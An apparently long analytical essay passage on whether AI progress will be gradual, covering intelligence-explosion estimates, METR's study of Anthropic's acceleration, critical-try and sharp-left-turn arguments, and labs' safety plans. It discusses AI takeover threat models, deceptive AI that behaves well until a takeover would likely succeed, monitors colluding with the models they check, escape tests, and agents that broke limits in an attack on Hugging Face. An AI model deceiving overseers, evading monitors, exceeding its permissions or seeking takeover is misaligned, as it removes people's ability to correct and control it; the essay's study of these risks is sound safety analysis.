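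Forethought's middle estimate of r is about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling would take about 11 per cent less time than the last, so if the first took four months, the explosion would last about three years. The range includes both a much faster explosion and none at all.

The Forethought paper puts the chance that progress accelerates after full automation at about 60 per cent. It also gives rough guesses that automation would at first make progress 2 to 32 times as fast, and that software could then improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion before reaching its limits. The paper reports many simulations that combine these estimates, using values from the ranges. At least three years of AI progress happened within one year in about 60 per cent of the simulations, and at least ten years of progress did in about 20 per cent.

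These results depend on the initial speed-up as well as on r. If automation made progress eight times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, three years of progress would take four and a half months. A small r would therefore be reassuring only if the initial speed-up were also modest.

The evidence on the value of r is thin. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a forum post, finds that earlier estimates leave a substantial chance that r is above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But it describes the data behind those estimates as weak and the models as badly specified, and recommends targeted experiments instead. Past data are also hard to extrapolate from because human researchers had a growing supply of chips, which AI researchers in a software-only explosion would not have.

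### Experiments need chips

To judge most new training methods, researchers have to train models and see what happens, which takes a lot of computing power. Large numbers of automated AI researchers would need chips for these experiments as well as for running themselves.

This shortage could stop an explosion even if r is well above 1. Suppose labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that doubling the workforce without adding chips makes research only 1.4 times as fast. If r is 1.5, successive doublings then take 4, 4.5 and 5 months, instead of 4, 3.2 and 2.5 months without the shortage. Progress slows a little with each doubling, and would accelerate only if r were above 2.

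Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider both this bottleneck and the months it takes to train a new AI system from scratch. They conclude that both have possible workarounds. They point out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If doubling the software level also halves the compute an experiment needs, the company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Labour and experiments then both double, so the first table applies again.

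Whether that reply answers the objection depends mostly on how much AI researchers can learn from small models. Researchers may need very large training runs to see whether some methods work, and companies keep making their largest runs larger. A company can use a gain in efficiency to finish a training run sooner or to train a bigger model in the same time, but it can't do both in full.

### METR's study of Anthropic

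The best evidence about the loop so far comes from METR, whose researchers studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

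METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The main public evidence for this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR found that since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

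The estimate depends a lot on how the data are analysed. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The benchmarks are also getting too easy for the models.

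Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the acceleration, because the faster trend is clear only when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change in pace. A government that tracks only the products on sale could therefore miss an intelligence explosion.

If Anthropic's progress had sped up only because it was buying chips at a faster rate, that would not be evidence of a feedback loop. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of it. It thinks other factors probably played a larger part when progress first sped up in late 2025.

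This attribution to AI is the most important claim in the study and the hardest to check. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain too. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capability and safety research, but Anthropic dropped that part midway. A shift of computing power towards capability research could have sped up progress without any help from AI.

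METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Where AI researchers still fall short

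Partial automation of AI research gives a limited speed-up because people still have to do the remaining work. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the other half at their usual pace, research would go only twice as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. The remaining human work therefore limits research until automation is nearly complete, when a little more automation speeds it up greatly. This gives sceptics a reason to doubt that an explosion has begun, but also a reason not to expect much warning before one.

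AI is also weaker at research that needs judgement, as METR's November tests showed. METR's figures for Anthropic cover only well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR is uncertain how far the figures apply to broader work. Choosing a question and judging an answer take different skills from carrying out a well-specified task. If people have to check every result, the loop can't go much faster than they can check.

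The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to transform AI research as it has mathematics, where it has recently solved many famous problems. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, whereas earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away.

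AI research resembles mathematics in one way, since a computer can check whether a new training method gets a better score. But checking a formal proof usually takes little compute, whereas testing a training method may require an expensive training run. Models can therefore practise on proofs millions of times, but far less often on frontier training runs.

### Warnings and forecasts

On 28 September 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper warns that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions. The paper argues that the feedback loop could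 overcome both diminishing returns and the tasks that are hard to automate, although it calls the evidence for this preliminary. It urges governments to find out how far automation has gone and to prepare ways to constrain it.

According to Anthropic, by August 2026 AI was completing 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research and development tasks that would take its staff days.

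METR's study then changed many forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year, according to Mowshowitz. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's figures to estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of this by November below 4 per cent. The estimate puts the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of an intelligence explosion in 2027.

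Lifland and colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without AI. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent. They tried several methods:

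| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's own model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Steady growth in AI's research judgement at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in how much each gain on the capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of work that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
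| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures, so a mistake in those would move several dates at once. The earliest date comes from a model in which the present situation was very unlikely. Keeping only the simulations that match the present makes the model fit the data, but it doesn't fix whatever made the model wrong. However, the straight-line extrapolation reaches 2027 without assuming any further acceleration.

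### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra thinks METR's result matters far more than the attack on Hugging Face. She works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work about tenfold. She also thinks the study shows that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

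Cotra argues that progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for progress overall to be twice as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

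Researchers also need experiments to find better algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, which is four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so labour has to keep growing faster than it did before to maintain the new pace. This brings her estimate to about ten times. Informal reports from Anthropic staff put the speed-up at about 12 times.

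Cotra compares this to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. If AI can already speed up researchers this much, better AI should speed them up even more, which would produce better AI sooner. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The tenfold figure is quite sensitive to her assumptions. A threefold speed-up in algorithms would need only about five times as much labour, instead of nine, if labour mattered twice as much as experiments, and 27 times as much if labour mattered half as much as experiments.

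It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's automation figures. Even if the 26 per cent of work that AI did with little supervision in August took people no time, research as a whole would go ten times as fast only if people did the other 74 per cent more than seven times as fast with AI's help. That isn't impossible, because AI assists with much of the work that people still direct, and automation has probably gone further since August. But it seems at least as plausible that labour sped up much less and something else caused part of the acceleration.

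### The premise that divides them

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but thinks the feedback loop is far too weak to cause an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In a self-sustaining loop, a 10 per cent improvement in AI would lead to enough extra research for another 10 per cent, and so on. At the strength Naam estimates, the first 10 per cent would lead to only another 1 or 2 per cent, and then to almost nothing.

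Naam's main reason is that progress keeps getting harder. Companies already need exponentially more resources to maintain the current pace, so they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that OpenAI's data show a weak feedback loop. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. He admits he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

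Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's study has since made that claim hard to maintain about Anthropic. His argument about diminishing returns holds up better, and Cotra's calculation gives it some support. If she is right, making researchers ten times as fast has only doubled the pace of progress. An explosion would need AI to keep multiplying research labour by large factors, with each round arriving at least as soon as the last.

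Naam and Cotra therefore disagree mainly about whether, on a fixed number of chips, each improvement in AI brings enough extra research to produce the next improvement at least as quickly. In the simple model, the question is whether r is still above 1 after accounting for the resources that experiments use. According to the GovAI paper, it could be. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 doesn't depend entirely on a software-only explosion, because present trends might lead to superhuman AI researchers without one, but what happens after that depends heavily on whether one occurs.

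METR's study can't settle this question. While AI is taking over work from people, research speeds up even if r is low, because each newly automated task frees people to work on the others. We'd expect the pace of research to double early in an intelligence explosion, but also if automation gave research a large boost that later faded.

The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, suspects that the argument matters less than people in AI safety think. Introducing the essay, he wrote that AI in 2040 will look godlike whether or not there is an intelligence explosion in 2027. In November, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he doubted that "Will there be an explosion?" was the right question for debates about safety. But thirteen extra years would matter enormously to anyone who plans to find and fix faults as AI develops.

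The answer should become clear once AI does nearly all the research, since progress would then either keep accelerating or start to slow. But that answer might come very late. If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes four months, developers who wait for three doublings to be sure of the trend would have less than ten months left before the explosion reaches its limits.

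## Can learning from deployment fail even when progress is smooth?

Iterative deployment would fail in an intelligence explosion because developers would have too little time to fix problems. There are three arguments that it could also fail in a slow, smooth takeoff, even if developers finished every fix before the next system arrived.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky included the best known of these arguments in a long list of reasons for pessimism in June 2022. He and Soares then made it central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It goes roughly like this:

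1. At some point, AI systems will be able to take over the world if they try.
2. If they succeed, nobody gets a chance to correct the mistake.
3. Everything developers learn by trial and error before then will come from systems that could not have taken over.
4. Those lessons will not be good enough for the first systems that could.

None of these premises is about speed or jumps. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that even if the move from failures people can learn from to failures that kill them is smooth, lessons from the first kind still have to hold for the second. The correction lag for a successful takeover is infinite, so slower progress can't make it short enough.

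Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares the problem to launching a space probe. NASA had flown other probes, tested this one on the ground and understood the relevant physics before it launched the Mars Observer in 1992, but it lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and built up during 11 months in zero gravity, which ground tests could not faithfully reproduce. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between tests and real conditions is much wider for AI, because developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood space. He also argues that an AI's incentives change once it could win, so its earlier behaviour may not show what it would do then, just as lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal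 a billion.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that there will be a critical try but expects developers to learn a lot before it, for example by studying small-scale versions of alignment failures. He also sees no need for one big leap, because developers can keep training AI as it gradually becomes more intelligent. He thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, which Yudkowsky's side often cites because it shaped humans to leave descendants but produced humans who use contraception. Christiano argues that if the smartest of the friendly humans had carefully bred people for friendliness, the breeding would plausibly have kept working even as people became far more capable than they are today.

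Yudkowsky complained in 2026 that critics think he says developers can learn nothing beforehand, when he means they won't learn enough. The AI researcher Sam Marks replied that Yudkowsky's post hadn't changed his mind, because it didn't explain why work with weaker systems would help so little. His objection seems fair, because although the probe example shows that careful preparation can fall short, we can't infer from it how well lessons from weaker AI systems will apply to stronger ones.

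Small steps don't guarantee safety. If each of ten generations has a 5 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the total risk is about 40 per cent. Small steps help only if developers use what they learn from one generation to make the next one safer.

### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, gives a reason to expect lessons from deployment to fail. He predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI starts to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, while its good behaviour doesn't carry over. He imagines a company that trains an AI in video games to follow instructions and to let certain characters remove it from the game. When the AI's abilities extend to the real world, it still thinks accurately, because the same ways of thinking are useful almost everywhere, but its willingness to let people shut it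 down doesn't last, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to keep running.

Soares expects capabilities to leap forward, which would be a discontinuity. He also expects skills to carry over to new situations better than good behaviour does. The second claim could be true even if capabilities grew smoothly, but then we'd expect developers to see some of the damage early, as each generation of models took on less familiar work.

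It is hard to say what would prove Soares wrong in time. He doesn't count an AI's good answers to moral questions as evidence, and he admits that sceptics may remain sceptical until it is too late. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a left turn might too, but he can't specify those levels in advance.

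A more optimistic commenter on *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* argued that if scaling is fairly smooth, developers can gain experience with each generation and add whatever was missing to the training of the next. The commenter conceded that this argument could fail if there is recursive self-improvement. Someone replied that the absence of a sharp left turn so far is a poor reason to expect there will never be one. The post traces the dispute partly to different assumptions about how much people supervise the AI, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

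A useful test would be to take a safety method that works on one generation of models, leave it unchanged, and measure how well it works on the next few. If it remained nearly as effective as models became much more capable and autonomous, Soares's case would be weaker. The evidence from GPT-6.1 Astra is mixed, since OpenAI's tests carried over to the new model better than its fixes did.

### Who checks the next generation?

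Developers could also use each generation of AI to help check the next. Christiano predicted in 2022 that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. He added that in virtually every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. Human researchers therefore wouldn't have to find every solution themselves.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which speaks only for its author, argues against this hope. It replies to OpenAI's 2025 statement describing its change of view on continuity. The response points out that nobody knows how capable an AI must be to solve alignment, how capable it must be to cause a catastrophe, or whether those levels really differ. If AI reaches the dangerous level first, it could cause a catastrophe before it can help solve alignment, even if progress is smooth.

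The response also says OpenAI uses "continuous" as if it meant slow and manageable, while expecting AI to transform the world within a few years. A predictable upheaval can still be dangerous. Finally, the response says OpenAI should have to prove, before building its AI, that it won't kill everyone. This criticism is stronger than the claim that OpenAI recognises only evidence from building frontier models, because OpenAI had written that it learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", which allows for both kinds of evidence.

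Christiano's forecast should be checked now, because METR thinks Anthropic's progress has already roughly doubled in pace. The early evidence doesn't support it well. AI helped analyse the Hugging Face attack, but it is still poor at designing evaluations. Measuring how much AI has sped up alignment research, as METR has estimated for capabilities, would help settle whether useful help arrives before serious danger.

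Some researchers doubt that any single model will be able to take over. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that fewer people now think alignment has to work the first time. It quotes Garriga-Alonso, who argues that new models require too much capital for any one of them to suddenly gain a decisive advantage. If so, developers could fail many times and recover.

Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, also thinks people should try to keep any single AI from becoming able to take over. But he describes other ways for humans to lose power:

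| How AI could take over | What could prevent it |
|---|---|
| One agent acts alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop it |
| Several agents work together | Stop them from coordinating, and rely less on AI to restrain AI |
| Several agents seize power separately within a short time | Hard to prevent, because they don't need to communicate |
| Several agents seize power separately over a long time | Notice and reverse each attempt before the next |

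If people need several powerful AI systems to restrain another, those systems might together be able to take over. The plan to have AI check AI therefore needs the restraining systems to be trustworthy, or at least unable to coordinate with the system they restrain.

### Sudden effects from smooth causes

*A non-review* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a sharp line between superintelligent AI and everything before it. If the line is blurred, AI with a small chance of taking over should come before AI with a good one, and developers might learn from its failed attempts. The next argument, a version of which Yudkowsky made in 2021, gives a reason why those attempts might never happen:

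1. An AI's chance of a successful takeover rises gradually.
2. An AI that wants to take over behaves well until its chance is good enough.
3. Until then, developers can't tell it from an AI that they can trust.

If all three are true, the first visible attempt could be the one that succeeds. How long the AI waits depends on how much it values continued good behaviour. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100 points and being caught at 0. If it values continued good behaviour at 2 points, it should try as soon as its chance of success exceeds 2 per cent, and almost all such early attempts would fail. If it values continued good behaviour at 90 points, it should wait until its chance exceeds 90 per cent.

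Better monitoring would delay the patient AI's attempt by lowering its chance of success. But if the AI judged its chances correctly, it would still wait until they rose above 90 per cent. The extra time could be very valuable, but developers couldn't count on surviving the attempt and learning from it.

Gradualists reply that early deceptive AIs will probably be neither patient nor good at judging their chances of success. Marks and Kulveit both think clumsy deception may come before competent deception. An AI that overestimates its chances will try too soon. An AI that expects developers to replace it within months also has less reason to wait, unless it expects its successor to share its goals.

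Christiano adds that training favours AI that produces impressive results, so it selects against AI that hides its abilities. That is a good reason to expect developers to know roughly what their systems can do, but a weaker reason to expect them to know what those systems want, because an AI can demonstrate its abilities while hiding its aims. Christiano accepts that sufficiently capable AI could behave well in training from many different motives, and that a takeover could look like an abrupt coup.

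He also rejects the idea that deception would hide so many other problems that solving it would hardly help. He argues that developers lose anyway if they fail to solve deception, and that if they succeed, they can study the problems that come after it.

So the dispute depends on whether AI becomes patient before it becomes good at deception. Developers could test this by giving a model what looks like a real chance to escape and varying how likely the attempt seems to succeed. If the model misbehaved only when success looked nearly certain, that would be a sign of patience. If it never misbehaved, that would be some evidence of good aims, but only if it believed the chance was real. Yudkowsky compares such tests to philosophers trying to judge how a boy will behave as a future dictator by watching him when he knows they are watching.

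The attack on Hugging Face supports the gradualists because the agents acted for a small reward instead of waiting for a better chance, though later models may wait.

Safeguards can also fail suddenly without anyone trying to deceive. In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The rubber seals in a booster joint had stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape. One seal was a backup for the other, but the cold affected both. The coldest earlier launch had been at about 12°C, and this one was at about 2°C.

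The same could happen to layers of AI monitoring. Two monitors that each miss one attack in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if their errors are independent. If they miss the same attacks, they will still miss one in ten. Developers would need to check how much their monitors' errors overlap, and to test the monitors against increasingly strong attacks until they fail, to learn how much margin is left.

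A repair can even destroy the means of making further repairs. In 1982, NASA sent its Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update meant to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates.

However, hot gas had damaged seals on several flights before the *Challenger* disaster, and engineers advised against launching in such cold weather, so it is not a clean example of failure without warning. Gradualists are right that a safeguard may show signs of strain before it fails, but in this case the people in charge saw the signs and launched anyway.

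### Changes that nobody stops

NASA's managers had grown used to damaged seals because every earlier shuttle had come back. The third argument predicts a similar reaction to the steady growth of AI:

1. Each increase in AI's abilities or authority benefits whoever makes it and does little visible harm.
2. People compare each step with the previous one and get used to it.
3. As they hand over more, they lose the means to take it back.

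Small changes can add up, and by the time people object to the total, they may be unable to reverse it. Suppose people hand over 5 per cent of their remaining decisions to AI each year. After 20 years they make about 36 per cent of the decisions they started with. An alarm set to go off when they lose 10 per cent in one year would never sound, but one that measured the loss since the start would.

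*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the best-known case for this danger. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, for example, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, that dependence weakens, and so does people's control through voting and buying. These losses can reinforce one another, since people with less economic power also find it harder to influence politics. This can happen without any AI plotting against people, so making each system obey its owner would not solve the problem.

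The same habit could make people ignore warnings of a takeover. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, predicts that slightly better escape attempts will soon stop being news. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, on the same site, adds that a warning is of little use to developers who don't know how to fix the problem. Christiano partly agrees. He thinks companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time.

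But Carlsmith argues that separate grabs for power are easier to stop when they are spread over a long period. If two systems escape six months apart, people have more time to deal with the first before the second escapes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also points out that handing over work doesn't by itself mean losing control, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

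This reply has some historical support. Governments removed lead from petrol and phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, although both had been in use for decades. But industry had workable substitutes, and the people who demanded these changes could still use votes, courts and economic influence. Kulveit argues that AI could weaken those means of correction as it advances.

The dispute is therefore about whether people can still reverse a step once they rely on it. A hospital could test this by running without AI for a day, and a government could time how long it takes to replace an AI supplier. If these tests get harder every year while the service keeps improving, few users will complain, even though it is becoming less realistic for people to take the work back.

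## Which plans rely on gradual progress?

OpenAI's iterative deployment is probably the best-known plan that relies on gradual progress, but such plans differ in what must be gradual. Google DeepMind's plan depends on AI capabilities rising smoothly as the company puts more computing power and research into them. A 2024 plan by Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, depended on danger rising in step with capability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly even if its capabilities improve fast. Any one of these expectations could be wrong even if the others are right.

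### Google DeepMind's plan

In DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues recommend learning from deployment for most risks, by releasing a technology in stages, watching for harm, then tightening the safeguards that turn out to matter. They reject this approach for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, because waiting for one to happen would be too dangerous. During the Manhattan Project, for example, scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis.

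Someone who acts before seeing the evidence may prepare for the wrong danger. Continuous progress makes this less likely, because DeepMind only has to prepare for the next few models. Its plan therefore focuses on AI that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new risks from superintelligence to future work.

To prevent misuse, DeepMind tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and chooses a score at which safeguards become necessary. It can then forecast when a model will reach that score and have the safeguards ready by then, including restricted access, monitoring of users and protection against theft of the model.

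DeepMind's plan has two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The first is better training. People struggle to judge work beyond their own ability, so two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, whose verdict then guides training. The second assumes the first has failed. DeepMind would treat the model like an untrusted employee, with limited access to company systems. A monitor that costs little to run would check the model's output and pass anything suspicious to a more capable monitor.

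All of this is meant to support a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. For the models of 2025, Shah and colleagues thought it was enough to argue that a model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried, but they warned that this argument might soon stop holding. A developer would then have to argue that its monitors would catch harmful behaviour in time. That argument fails if the monitors are also misaligned and cover for the model.

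Progress that is continuous in its inputs can still accelerate sharply in calendar time, which shortens the time a safety margin lasts. Suppose DeepMind has safeguards it trusts for the next fourfold increase in effective compute. Estimates by Genewein and colleagues imply that effective compute grows 12- to 24-fold a year, so the margin would last five to seven months. If AI made that growth ten times as fast, the margin would last two to three weeks.

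Shah and colleagues accept that they might have very little time to react, so they plan to have AI do more of the safety work. This may be the weakest part of the plan, because safety work would have to speed up about as much as capability research. AI is still poor at designing evaluations, which is a bad sign because the plan depends on testing each new model. The plan could therefore fail even if progress is continuous, and DeepMind would then have to slow down until its safeguards caught up.

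The best evidence against the continuity assumption would be a model that passed several danger thresholds at once after an ordinary increase in compute and research, when DeepMind had expected those thresholds to be several models away. A year of very fast progress wouldn't refute the assumption. If DeepMind published its forecasts before each big training run, outsiders could also check whether a model had passed the thresholds earlier than expected.

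After such a jump, DeepMind would still have its monitors, access limits and security, but it would have tested them only on much weaker models, so nobody would know whether they still worked. Shah and colleagues say that after a large enough jump they would very likely have missed some major problem. DeepMind deliberately chose safeguards that it can add quickly to the kind of AI it already builds. Shah and colleagues also support slower research that might give stronger guarantees, such as mathematical proofs about how software behaves, but the plan doesn't rely on it.

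### Bowman's "Checklist"

Bowman's "The Checklist" set out what Anthropic, or a company like it, would have to get right. He was giving his own view, and said that most people at Anthropic would disagree with at least a few major points. He divided the work into three chapters, which he matched to Anthropic's scale of how much protection a model needs:

| Chapter | The strongest AI | What the company has to do |
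|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can't yet replace people in every job that they can do remotely | Stay near the frontier, build monitoring, write tests for the next level of danger, prepare to pause |
| 2 | Can replace them, and greatly speeds up AI research | Keep out the best state hackers, and solve alignment completely before chapter 3 |
| 3 | Broadly superhuman | Help place the big decisions with legitimate institutions, since it should have finished its safety work |

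Bowman explicitly assumed that risk and capability rise together in a fairly predictable way. On that assumption, the company could start with imperfect alignment, because it would probably catch a misbehaving model before the damage became catastrophic. It could also test only at intervals. If each test is triggered well below the dangerous level, the company can safely train a model that doesn't trigger it a little further before testing again. Bowman expected these margins to become unsustainable in chapter 2, once AI was speeding up research. The company would then have to assess every significant advance, including tricks discovered by users.

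The premise that risk grows with capability still looks roughly right over the long run. METR's reviewers thought Anthropic's models posed a low risk mainly because their capabilities were limited, which suggests that the risk will grow as they become more capable. But capability has been a poor guide to how risk changes from one model to the next. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke its limits less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Astra then got worse again. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents' persistence, the impossible tasks and the shared message board mattered as much as the agents' skill. A company that chose its safeguards by measuring ability alone would have overlooked those other factors.

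Anthropic also seems to have reached part of Bowman's chapter 2 before the end of chapter 1. In May 2026, it said that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code accepted into its software (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*), and METR now thinks the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. Bowman expected an acceleration like this in chapter 2, from AI that could replace human researchers, but AI still needs people for the most important parts of model training. Bowman did say that chapter 2 would probably begin gradually and ambiguously, and that it might end abruptly.

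People who can't tell which chapter they are in may also start its tasks too late. Bowman wanted defences against the most advanced state hackers by the time AI was visibly close to starting an intelligence explosion. One reader replied that a company would need them as soon as AI made its researchers more than five times as productive. Cotra estimates that AI already makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, which would put the company past that point. Christiano thinks AI companies' security is still too weak.

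The plan's goals have held up better than its schedule, and Bowman took the goals more seriously from the start. Safeguards that would stop a model even if it were trying to do serious harm are worth having whatever its test scores. So are safety rules that pass what he called the LeCun Test. Rules pass if another company that adopted them would behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everyone could see, even with someone in charge who thinks the worries about AI are mostly nonsense.

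The deadline for alignment is harder to defend. Bowman wanted a complete solution by the end of chapter 2, but nobody can now say when that chapter will end. Mowshowitz complained that the plan required a company to solve alignment without explaining how, and two years later no company knows how to do it.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its transformative effects to take decades. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies have to turn it into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives the example of language models, which companies built into code editors that individuals then used to make simple apps.

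Each stage has its own speed limits, and they are strictest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, quotes this passage but disputes that AI will spread so slowly.

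AI's effects can be slow even if its capabilities advance quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people shouldn't adopt their view because a new model disappoints, or reject it because of a breakthrough. They also distinguished between making AI available and getting people to use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used one on any given day.

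Gradual capability gives the developer time to test and monitor its models, while gradual effects give everyone else time to prepare, even if the developer's safeguards fail. Suppose a new model makes an unexpected leap in medicine but hospitals take ten years to adopt it. DeepMind's safeguards might fail, because it designed them for a weaker model, but doctors and regulators would have ten years to adjust. If medical AI instead improved smoothly and every hospital adopted each new version within a week, DeepMind could test each model as planned, but the hospitals would have no time to find out whether they could still manage without AI.

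Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) suggests that experts could use AI to look for security holes in schools, hospitals and power grids, and that companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders better. They prefer this to restricting access to powerful models, because they think rivals and open models are at most a few months behind the frontier. A single discovery that makes models cheaper to train could defeat a defence that relies mainly on restrictions.

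However, slow adoption doesn't slow down attackers. A criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, without retraining staff or waiting for a regulator. The journalist Derek Thompson took up this problem in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he agreed with them that AI would affect jobs slowly but thought its risks could justify extraordinary government action. They replied that their case on misuse depends on whether a new capability helps defenders more than attackers, and had never depended on slow adoption. Software that finds security holes far faster than people can has been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited from it because they know their own systems better. They concede that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that AI might upset the balance again.

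Narayanan and Kapoor's view is harder to defend when AI causes harm on its own. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that controlling AI without aligning it didn't seem particularly hard. But the attack on Hugging Face took place during a test, before OpenAI had deployed the model behind most of it. They could fairly answer that OpenAI should have isolated the agents properly, but that would make the attack a failure of control at one of the companies best equipped to prevent it.

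### The 2026 revision

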